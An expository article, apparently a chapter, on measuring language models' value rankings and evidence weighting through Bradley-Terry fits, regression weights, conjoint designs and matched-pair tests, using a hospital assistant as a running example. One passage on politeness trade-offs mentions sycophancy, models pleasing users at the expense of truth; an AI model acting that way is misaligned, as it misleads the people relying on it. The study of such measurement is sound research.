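A single ranking assumes that preferences are transitive. If a model puts safety above personal choice and personal choice above honesty, it should also put safety above honesty. But if safety beats personal choice, personal choice beats honesty, and honesty beats safety, each 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which hides the three clear preferences.

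Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that such cycles become rare as models grow. They asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which the worth of an outcome x varies around an average μₓ with variance σₓ²:

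P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random preferences. The fitted scores also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models get larger.

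Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting scores to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They propose a test that improves one of the options. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ has more of what makes A good, the model should also prefer A+ to B. Otherwise its preferences are circular, with A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

A study that MINT presents online as *Incoherent Values?* turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. When two versions of the same outcome were compared directly, models chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But against a fixed alternative, the chance of choosing the ladder option rose or held steady at every step up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. In an example from the online version, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between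 ten minutes of human happiness and saving an alligator's life. The model became less likely to choose the happiness when its intensity rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it reached the highest level on the ladder.

Model size did not explain the results. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74.3% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 58.6%. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, and raised the smallest model's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%.

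The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A ladder has six steps, and one dip fails the whole sequence. If dips were independent, a chance of about 8% at each step would produce a pass rate of 59.5%. A dip can also occur without creating a cycle. For example, a fall from 95% to 85% fails the test even though A+ still beats B. Random triples usually contain outcomes far apart in value, where mistakes are unlikely. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a model's position on the ladder helped to predict its held-out choices. Overall, the evidence supports a broad order in models' preferences but gives much less support to fine distinctions within it.

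### Order without magnitude

Even a reliable ranking does not show how much more one value matters than another. A large gap in scores means that one value wins consistently. The model could care far more about that value, or it could apply a slight preference every time. Like influence, the gap also depends on the sampling temperature, even when the option the model favours on each question stays the same.

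Averaging over cases causes a similar problem. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that when choices depend on a context the investigator doesn't record, the fit ranks options by their average chance of winning, not by their expected worth. Suppose personal choice matters slightly more than safety in six cases out of ten, and safety matters far more in the other four. An assistant that judges every case correctly will favour personal choice six times out of ten, so personal choice will rank first. A hospital that used this ranking to set a general rule would get the four most serious cases wrong.

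Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure how strong a model's preferences were by varying the number of lives in each option. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they asked which state of the world the model preferred, and the model could have taken this to mean which news it would rather hear. In a replication that spelled out who would die under each option, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions were much weaker.

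*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such figures hold when the task changes. Five models faced the same choices in a plain question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of 50 outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. The order was least stable in areas such as animal welfare and human life, so a hospital should run its tests within the task its assistant performs.

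A ranking may also fail to predict behaviour other than choices between the ranked options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models were then given writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could notice.

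## Estimating weights from decisions with several attributes

A real decision involves much more than a choice between two values. When the hospital's assistant recommends either discharge or another week on the ward, the options may differ at once in safety, respect for the patient's choice, cost and supporting evidence. An investigator with enough decisions of this kind can estimate a weight for each factor by regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best reproduce the decisions.

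### The lens model and policy capturing

Psychologists were estimating such weights from people's decisions decades before language models existed. Egon Brunswik described judgment as looking through a lens, because people often can't observe what they want to know and have to infer it from imperfect cues. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses a skyscraper's height from its number of floors and the heights of nearby buildings. A cue's validity is how well it predicts the true height, and its utilization is the weight the tourist gives it.

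Researchers estimate both with regressions on the same cues, one predicting the true heights and the other predicting the tourist's guesses. Policy capturing is the second regression used by itself, to recover a judge's weights from repeated judgments of cases whose cues vary. The lens model equation connects the two regressions:

r = G · Rₑ · Rⱼ + C · √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rⱼ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, Rⱼ measures how well they predict the judgments, and G measures how closely the two sets of predictions agree. C is the correlation between the parts that the regressions leave unexplained. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reports an average C of only about 0.08. If Rₑ is 0.7, Rⱼ is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is zero, r is 0.50.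 A formula that applied the judge's own weights with perfect consistency would raise Rⱼ to 1 and r to 0.63, so a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge.

Captured weights describe how a judge decides, even if the judgments are poor. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease on 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.001 with how long the patients lived. A judge can also use a good cue backwards. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers often ranked the texts in the wrong direction.

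The weights describe behaviour, which may come from a very different process. Someone who checks safety first and looks at other attributes only to break ties isn't adding up weighted attributes, but a regression could still predict that person's choices well by giving safety a very large weight. The method also assumes that the judge applies the same weights in every case. Scholten and colleagues criticise this assumption because people adjust their use of cues as they learn.

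### Conjoint analysis

Marketing researchers use the same idea to find out what buyers want from a product. Green and Rao introduced conjoint analysis to the field, according to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026). Early studies asked people to rate complete product descriptions, while many later versions ask them to choose between descriptions. The researcher invents the options, so can control which attributes appear together, which is impossible with a record of past decisions.

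Political scientists often report the results as average marginal component effects. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) defines such an effect as the change in the chance that people choose an option when one attribute moves from one level to another, averaged over the combinations of the other attributes. This is an influence averaged over many cases, so it depends, like any influence, on how close the choices were as well as on the weights.

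### The logistic choice model

The logistic formula for the hospital's three documents extends to options A and B that differ by degrees:

logit P(A) = β₀ + Σ βf · df,

where logit P(A) is the log-odds of A, df is how much better A is than B on factor f, and βf is the weight of that factor. The constant β₀ captures any leaning towards whichever option has the label A.

Suppose A is another week on the ward and B is discharge. A is one level better on safety and one level worse on patient choice, the weights are 1.2 and 0.6, and β₀ is zero. Then

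logit P(A) = 1.2 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.6,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.65.

If A were two levels worse on patient choice, the sum would be zero and the assistant would be equally likely to recommend either option. One level of safety is therefore worth two levels of patient choice to this assistant.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted this formula to four families of language models, each with and without extended reasoning. In one setting, the models chose between two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers used 400 problems to fit the weights and 100 to test them, and in every problem each option was better on at least one attribute. Across this and two similar settings, about policies and software, the fitted formula predicted 80.4% of choices in the test problems. They also replaced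 durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The fitted weights made that attribute the main driver in less than 2% of cases, which suggests that the method does not find influences that aren't there.

Most real options don't come with a score for each attribute. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge which of two replies to a user was better, and separately had them compare the replies on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. Even when two models picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Their weights differed more. The average correlation between different models' weights was 0.61, while weights estimated separately from two halves of the same model's data had a reliability of at least 0.91. Each model seems to have fairly stable priorities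 of its own.

The separate comparisons also help catch errors in the assistant's judgments. If the hospital's assistant misjudges which option is safer, a regression based on the clinicians' safety scores will make it look as if the assistant gives safety little weight. Asking it to compare the options on safety alone would reveal the error.

### Why raw weights can't be compared across models

Suppose a second assistant has the same priorities but its choices are twice as noisy. Both weights halve, to 0.6 for safety and 0.3 for patient choice, so the log-odds of A fall to 0.3 and P(A) falls to 0.57. Someone who compared only the safety weights would conclude that the first assistant cares twice as much about safety, although both assistants give safety twice the weight of patient choice.

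This happens because choices reveal only how large the weights are relative to the noise. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* writes the worth of an option as

U = βa + ε/σ,

where a stands for the attributes, ε is random error and a larger σ means less noise. Multiplying everything by σ leaves every choice unchanged but turns the weights into βσ. Most analyses set σ to 1, so differences in noise end up in the weights. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 has exactly this effect on a model that answers with a single token.

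*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor, access to the hotel club and three other features. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price, and adjusting for the units, gives the extra amount a model would pay for that feature.

| Model | Weight of club access | Weight of price | Implied value of club access per night |
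|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.94 | −1.17 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | −3.12 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.94 | −13.25 | HK$849 |

Gemini has the largest raw weight for club access because its choices followed the formula most closely, which inflated all its weights. It still has the lowest implied value for club access because price had more influence on its choices, relative to the other attributes, than it did for the other models.

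The models ran at a temperature of zero, so randomness in sampling can't account for the differences in noise. The noise term also covers anything in a case that the formula leaves out. If a model's choices fit the formula perfectly, no finite weights fit them best. For example, Gemini always chose the cheaper room when the prompt described the guest as a student on a tight budget. A larger weight on price would always have fitted those choices slightly better, so Reusens and colleagues could not estimate the weight.

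Ratios cancel the noise, but they become very large when the denominator is close to zero. The weight of price was probably close to zero for Gemini when the prompt described a business trip paid for by the company, and the implied value of club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a review of studies of patients' preferences, recommends giving a margin of error for each ratio. Another solution is to estimate noise and preferences separately, as *Guidance or Misdirection?* does in a study of choices about medical devices.

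Even a good ratio applies only to the setting where the investigator measured it. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version of a product when the prompt suggested a treat as when it suggested a routine purchase. The prompts also changed the models' sensitivity to price and quality, but the direction varied by model and wording. A hospital that estimated its assistant's weights from routine discharges should not assume that those weights hold in an emergency.

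### Comparing language models with a court

Organisations often want an assistant to reach the same decisions they would, and in the same way. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested this on 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions under Article 6, the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them.

GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no features, covering matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten language models received these structured profiles and decided whether there had been a violation. Weller and Barkett then fitted a logistic regression to the court's decisions and another to each model's, and compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity:

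cos = Σ βcourt,f · βmodel,f / (‖βcourt‖ · ‖βmodel‖).

The double bars stand for the length of a list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if the weights are proportional, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Multiplying all of a model's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so this measure avoids the scale problem. However, it can overstate how similar two models' priorities are. An assistant with weights of 1.2 for safety and 0.6 for patient choice has a similarity of 0.8 to an assistant with those weights swapped, because both give positive weight to both factors.

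The ten models' scores varied widely, from −0.21 to 0.84. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast both scored 0.84, followed by GPT-5.4 at 0.82, Qwen 3.6 Plus at 0.75, Gemma 4 at 0.71 and Minimax M2.7 at 0.59. Mistral Large (0.08), DeepSeek-v3.2 (0.06) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.06) were close to zero, and GPT-5.4-nano scored −0.21. Neither price nor performance on general benchmarks predicted the order.

In a second round, the prompt described the court's policy by labelling each feature a strong, moderate or weak indicator according to its fitted weight. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, three of them by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.4-nano rose by 0.91 to about 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.68 to about 0.63, and Minimax M2.7 by 0.18 to about 0.77. The models that already resembled the court had little room to improve.

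A third version told each model how its own weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This worked less reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 0.76, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started as one of the best performers, fell by 0.35.

All these comparisons rely on estimates of the court's weights, which are themselves uncertain. The regression used to estimate them has an AUC of only 0.714, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen non-violation 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges read whole cases, and the 45 features evidently omit much of what influenced them. Errors in the estimated weights also tend to pull similarities towards zero, so even a model with exactly the court's priorities would probably score below 1. The difference between 0.84 and 0.82 is therefore meaningless, but the gap between 0.84 and −0.21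 is much harder to dismiss.

Similarity to the court's weights correlated at 0.85 with accuracy, measured as agreement with the court's rulings. This is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the court's weights come from the same rulings.

### When the organisation's own weights are suspect

Weller and Barkett repeated the exercise with the German Credit Dataset, which contains a bank's decisions on 1,000 consumer loans. Each loan has 20 attributes, such as its length and the applicant's credit history and employment. They also include age, sex combined with marital status, and whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Anti-discrimination law now protects such characteristics, so a model that matched the bank's decisions perfectly might be copying its discrimination.

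On a subset with equal numbers of good and bad risks, the five models tested had a similarity to the bank of between −0.25 and 0.06. Their accuracy was between 44% and 54%, while a regression on the bank's own decisions reached 71.5%. Models with similar accuracy could have very different policies. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. Random noise in the models' decisions does not explain the poor match with the bank, because the attributes predicted each model's decisions with an AUC above 0.9.

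Stating the bank's policy moved every model towards it, but none got above 0.21. The models adopted some parts of the policy more than others:

| Attribute | Bank's share of weight | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | Not reported | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Length of loan | Not reported | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Amount of loan | Not reported | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

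The share for foreign workers was 0.13 for the bank and at first averaged 0.11 for the models. It then fell for four of the five models and stayed the same for Grok. Part of this decline is automatic, because each share comes from a list of weights scaled to a fixed length, so a rise in some shares lowers others. But the falls from 0.15 to 0.03 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.12 to 0.02 for GPT-5.4-mini look too large for scaling alone to explain.

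Weller and Barkett interpret the pattern as resistance to using protected attributes, but they can't establish its cause. Training may have taught the models to avoid discrimination, or they may be poor at adopting any unfamiliar policy. The models were also close to guessing on this task, so it is a weak test of whether they can follow instructions about it. An auditor can still learn from the weights that the bank relied on protected attributes and that telling a model to follow the bank's policy didn't make the model rely on them too, neither of which is visible in the accuracy figures.

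### Factors that travel together

Regression can't separate the effects of factors that always appear together, as with the hospital's trials and journals, and it separates strongly correlated factors poorly. If safety and cost have a correlation of 0.9 across the cases, the margin of error on each weight is roughly 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or 2.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The formula may still predict new cases well as long as the two stay correlated in the same way, so good predictions don't prove that the weights are right.

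Weller and Barkett had to use the court's existing cases. Their regression penalises large weights, which keeps estimates stable but tends to spread weight across features that occur together. A designed experiment avoids this problem by balancing the cases. Freedman and Toni showed each pair of drugs in four versions, combining two attribute orders with two assignments of the A and B labels, so that neither position nor label could be mistaken for a preference.

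Balancing the listed attributes doesn't control for features that nobody listed. In the hotel study, the description of club access mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed those details, Llama's implied value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. People's ratings show a similar pattern. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings of AI responses. The accompanying survey had never asked about length, formatting or refusal language, but these features were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about.

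Researchers sometimes make two factors vary together on purpose. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this to test whether a model that sees a user's choices learns the value behind them or a surface preference that happened to accompany it. The paper gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain the options at length, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could learn to look for good explanations or for family doctors.

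The benchmark first shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a value and a surface feature always go together. For instance, a user might always prefer a formal AI agent that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The test question then swaps the pairing, and the model must predict whether the user will choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. In the logistic formula, the examples fix only the sum of the two weights, while the test depends on their difference:

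logit P(model predicts the value) = βvalue − βsurface.

Nine models followed the value rather than the surface feature in only 30% of tests. A single logistic model fitted to all the tests would give the surface feature a weight 0.85 higher than the value's. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference. Telling the models to generalise from the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

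The examples support both predictions equally, so a model that follows the surface feature hasn't made a logical error. The benchmark measures which explanation models favour when the evidence fits both, and it concerns their guesses about a user, not their own priorities. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, so current ones may behave differently. The test design will stay useful for longer than the scores. For example, suppose a senior doctor's past decisions always favoured the less invasive treatment, and that treatment was always the cheaper one. The hospital could show those decisions to its assistant and then ask about a patient for whom the less invasive treatment costs more.

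### Competing aims in what a model says

An assistant also makes trade-offs when it decides how to phrase something. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) estimated these trade-offs with a model that psychologists had developed to explain human politeness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates between one and five stars. The language model chooses one of eight remarks, which use four descriptions and their negations, such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

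The politeness model gives each phrase u a total worth for a true rating s:

U(u) = ωinf · Uinf(u, s) + ωsoc · Usoc(u) + ωpre · Upre(u),

P(u) ∝ exp(α · U(u)).

Uinf is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating, and Usoc is the number of stars the listener would expect on average. Upre measures how well the phrase conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show. The three ω's are the weights, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the phrase with the highest weighted total. Because the weights are shares that sum to 1, α can account for the noise in the speaker's choices, which makes the weights easier to compare across models.

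A simplified example leaves out the third aim and uses only two phrases. Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" would be 80% sure of this and expect 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" would be 30% sure and expect 2.2 stars. With α at 3.5, a speaker who gives information a weight of 0.7 and kindness a weight of 0.3 says "terrible" 79% of the time. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker says it 33% of the time.

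Murthy and colleagues fitted the full model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions with a small reasoning budget projected more concern for information than versions without one. Instructions to be informative, kind or both shifted the systems' weights in the expected directions, and more than they shift people's. Telling the systems to make someone feel good lowered the weight on information and raised the weight on appearances. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth, but have not yet tested it on systems trained to be sycophantic.

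They also followed two smaller open models through further training, using two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data, so a developer may not be able to correct unwanted weights by changing the feedback data alone.

The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with about half the error of randomly chosen weights, which are a weak baseline. The three aims come from research on people, so they may miss other influences on a language model's choices. If a model simply prefers short phrases, the fit will attribute that preference to one of the aims or to noise. Attempts to extend the method from eight fixed phrases to free text ran into technical problems. A hospital could still adapt the method to study how its assistant delivers bad news, but it would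 first have to measure what patients infer from each phrase.

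## Measuring the influence of different kinds of evidence

In the hospital example, the trial's weight of 1.69 applies to the whole document. To measure the effect of a single property, such as the trial's study design or date, an investigator can write a matched pair, which is two versions of the same case that differ only in that property, and compare the assistant's choices.

### How matched pairs work

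Suppose the hospital writes 100 cases in two versions. In one, a doctor's report on a few patients finds that treatment B works better. In the other, a randomised trial reaches the same finding. When the trial replaces the report, 18 recommendations switch from A to B, 6 switch from B to A, and 76 stay the same. The shift is (18 − 6)/100, or 12 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. If the investigator had used different cases for the two versions and the choices had split about evenly, the margin would have been about 14 points. Reporting that 24 recommendations changed is also useful, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the shift.

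| Property | Change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | A trial becomes a report on a few patients | Finding, length, source |
| Quality | Many patients drop out of the trial | Design, finding |
| Independence | Two reports describe the same patients, not different ones | Number of reports, conclusions |
| Recency | The trial dates from 2005, not 2025 | Finding, place in the prompt |
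| Repetition | The prompt describes the trial twice | The underlying evidence |
| Order | The trial comes after the guideline, not before it | Every word of both documents |

Repetition and order add no information, so a shift caused by either is an error. The other four properties should often matter, though how much depends on the case.

### From web pages to controlled evidence

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested models on real web pages. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, contains disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with pages arguing for yes and for no. They showed a model one page from each side and asked for an answer. A page's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that page argued for. They tested each page against at least five opposing pages, in both page orders.

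The researchers then had a language model edit the pages that argued for yes. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a page. Compared with that control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening line that said which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, relied on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored stylistic signs of quality.

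That isn't clearly a mistake, because references that a language model adds to a page do not improve the research behind it, and rewriting the page in a more objective tone changes many words at once. To find out whether models respond to better evidence, researchers had to vary the evidence itself.

### Recognising a track record and acting on it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of different kinds of evidence using 500 fictional scenarios. Each scenario produced 48 separate requests, so each of the 13 models received 24,000. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The prompt also gives their track records in eight earlier cases, where one observer was right seven times and the other four.

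One request asks which observer has the better record. Another asks which location the evidence supports, without showing the model its answer to the first request. The researchers then swap the two records and leave everything else alone. The effect of the swap is

Δ = P(B | LH) − P(B | HL),

where H is the better record and L the worse one. In HL, the observer who supports A has the better record, and in LH the observer who supports B does.

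These are results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All columns after the first are shifts in percentage points:

| Model | Recognised the better record | History swap | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
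| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 39.4 |

GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could almost always identify which observer had the better record. When the observers' records were swapped, GPT-6 Sol changed its choice in every scenario, while Qwen3.8-27B never did.

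Qwen3.8-27B was worse at comparing the records than 99.5% suggests. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, it recognised that their records were equal in only 0.3% of cases, compared with 99% for GPT-6 Sol. The commercial models also used their providers' settings, while the Qwen models answered without reasoning first and always gave their top-scoring answer. If swapping the records had raised Qwen3.8-27B's probability of choosing B from 10% to 45%, its answer would have stayed the same and the measured shift would still have been zero.

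Event time, the time a report describes, measures recency. A trusted record gives the binder's location at 10:00, and a later report gives its location at either 08:00 or 12:00. The question is about 14:00, so the report should count for more if it describes 12:00. Evidence quality had less effect, between 0.8 and 15.1 points in the twelve models with usable results. But quality here meant only details such as whether a photograph showed all or part of an identifying tag, which is very different from the quality of a clinical trial.

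### Independent evidence and repeated evidence

Two reports provide more support if they come from separate observations than if they come from the same one. This difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, the two largest independence effects in the study.

Zhang and colleagues also started with one messenger passing on one observation and added to this in three steps. First the messenger repeated the observation, then a second messenger passed on the same observation, and finally the second messenger passed on an independent observation instead. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 2.7, 1.3 and 75.0 points at the three steps, so it responded almost entirely to the new evidence. Claude Opus 4.7's shifted by 17.3, 9.7 and 27.0 points. The first two steps, which added no evidence, together moved Claude's choices as far as the independent observation did.

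GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42.3 points at the last step, even though its independence effect in the table is only 0.7. The effect in the table is probably so small because that test also varied the quality of the observers' records. Record quality alone shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, which left little room for other factors to change them.

### Order on the page

The text-order effect is negative when a model favours whatever comes later in the prompt and positive when it favours whatever comes earlier. Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured later text, InternVL3.5-14B strongly favoured earlier text, and GPT-6 Sol was almost unaffected. Averaging can obscure a large effect in one condition. GPT-5.4's average was −13.8, but its effect was −1.7 when the report described the earlier time and −26.0 when it described the later time.

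The order of evidence also affects answers to health questions. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on 920 yes-or-no questions, each with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the supporting page first and 71.4% with it second. Accuracy was 82.4% with no pages, so the pair of pages gave no overall benefit even in the better order.

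Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, although at least 11.4% of its answers changed. Most of those changes must have cancelled out, so an investigator who looked only at accuracy would have missed them.

### Why the unresolved cases have no correct answer

Zhang and colleagues sent each model 24,000 requests, 9,000 of which have no correct answer. All the shifts in the table come from these 9,000. In them, the observers disagree and the scenario never reveals who was right, so even the observer with the worse record could be right. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how far the model's choice moves and don't mark either answer as wrong.

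A simple calculation still gives a sense of what would be reasonable. Suppose the observers are right as often as their records suggest, and both locations are equally likely at the start. The location backed by the better observer then has a probability of

(7/8 × 1/2) / (7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 87.5%.

Swapping the records would shift a model's choices by 100 points if it always chose the likelier location, and by 75 points if it chose each location as often as that location was likely to be correct. A shift of zero is hard to justify on these assumptions, although eight earlier cases are weak evidence of anyone's reliability.

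In another 1,000 requests, a trusted record determines the correct answer. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both answered all of these correctly in the 300 controlled scenarios, so an ordinary accuracy test of this kind would have given them the same score.

### Changing how a model uses evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether extra text in the prompt could change how three Qwen models used the same evidence. The first three columns of figures show the effect of swapping the records, and the last shows the size of the order effect, all in percentage points across the 500 scenarios:

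| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Order effect, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| The same facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| Organised facts and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 |

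The rule told the models to consider track records, quality, independence and timing, and not to decide based on order alone. It had the largest effect on how the two bigger models used track records, but that effect partly measures how well they follow instructions. The effect of restating the facts is more surprising, because the models already had those facts and received no advice about how to use them. Qwen3.5-9B ignored track records throughout, but the rule made it more responsive to independent evidence, raising that shift from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

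Restating the facts reduced Qwen3.5-27B's order effect by 35.2 points, but irrelevant text alone reduced it by 25.8. Without this control, the researchers would have credited the restated facts with the whole improvement. A hospital that adds a summary of the evidence to its prompts should also test irrelevant text in place of the summary.

### Whether the shift is the right size

Questions with known answers make it possible to judge whether a model moves too far or not far enough. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected about 96,000 biological hypotheses that published studies had tested directly, such as whether a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. A model sees up to 16 related results, but not the decisive one, and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. By adding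 results one at a time, the researchers can calculate the "weight of evidence" of result k:

wₖ = ln[pₖ / (1 − pₖ)] − ln[pₖ₋₁ / (1 − pₖ₋₁)],

where pₖ is the stated probability after k results. Despite its name, this measures influence in a single case, on the log-odds scale.

Igoe and colleagues then compared these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, which gave a slope, β. It is 1 if the changes are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. Suppose the hospital's assistant puts the probability that B is the better treatment at 30% before reading the trial and 70% afterwards, a change of 1.69 in log-odds. If β is 0.5, half of that change is justified, and the probability should have risen to 50%.

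Every model overreacted. An open Qwen3 model answering without reasoning had a β of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. Igoe and colleagues then trained that model to state accurate probabilities, which raised its β to 0.89. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had values between these two.

The models also disagreed with biologists about which results were most relevant. In the drug experiments, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. Claude Opus 5 favoured broad summaries over specific measurements. The biologists' ranking is also a judgement, so these disagreements are weaker evidence of error than the overreaction, which Igoe and colleagues checked against experimental results.

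### Trials, weak studies and retractions

Medical studies have examined research quality more directly, but with less control over what changes. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 284 conclusions from Cochrane reviews, which are widely respected summaries of medical research. The possible answers were that a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions 62.4% of the time.

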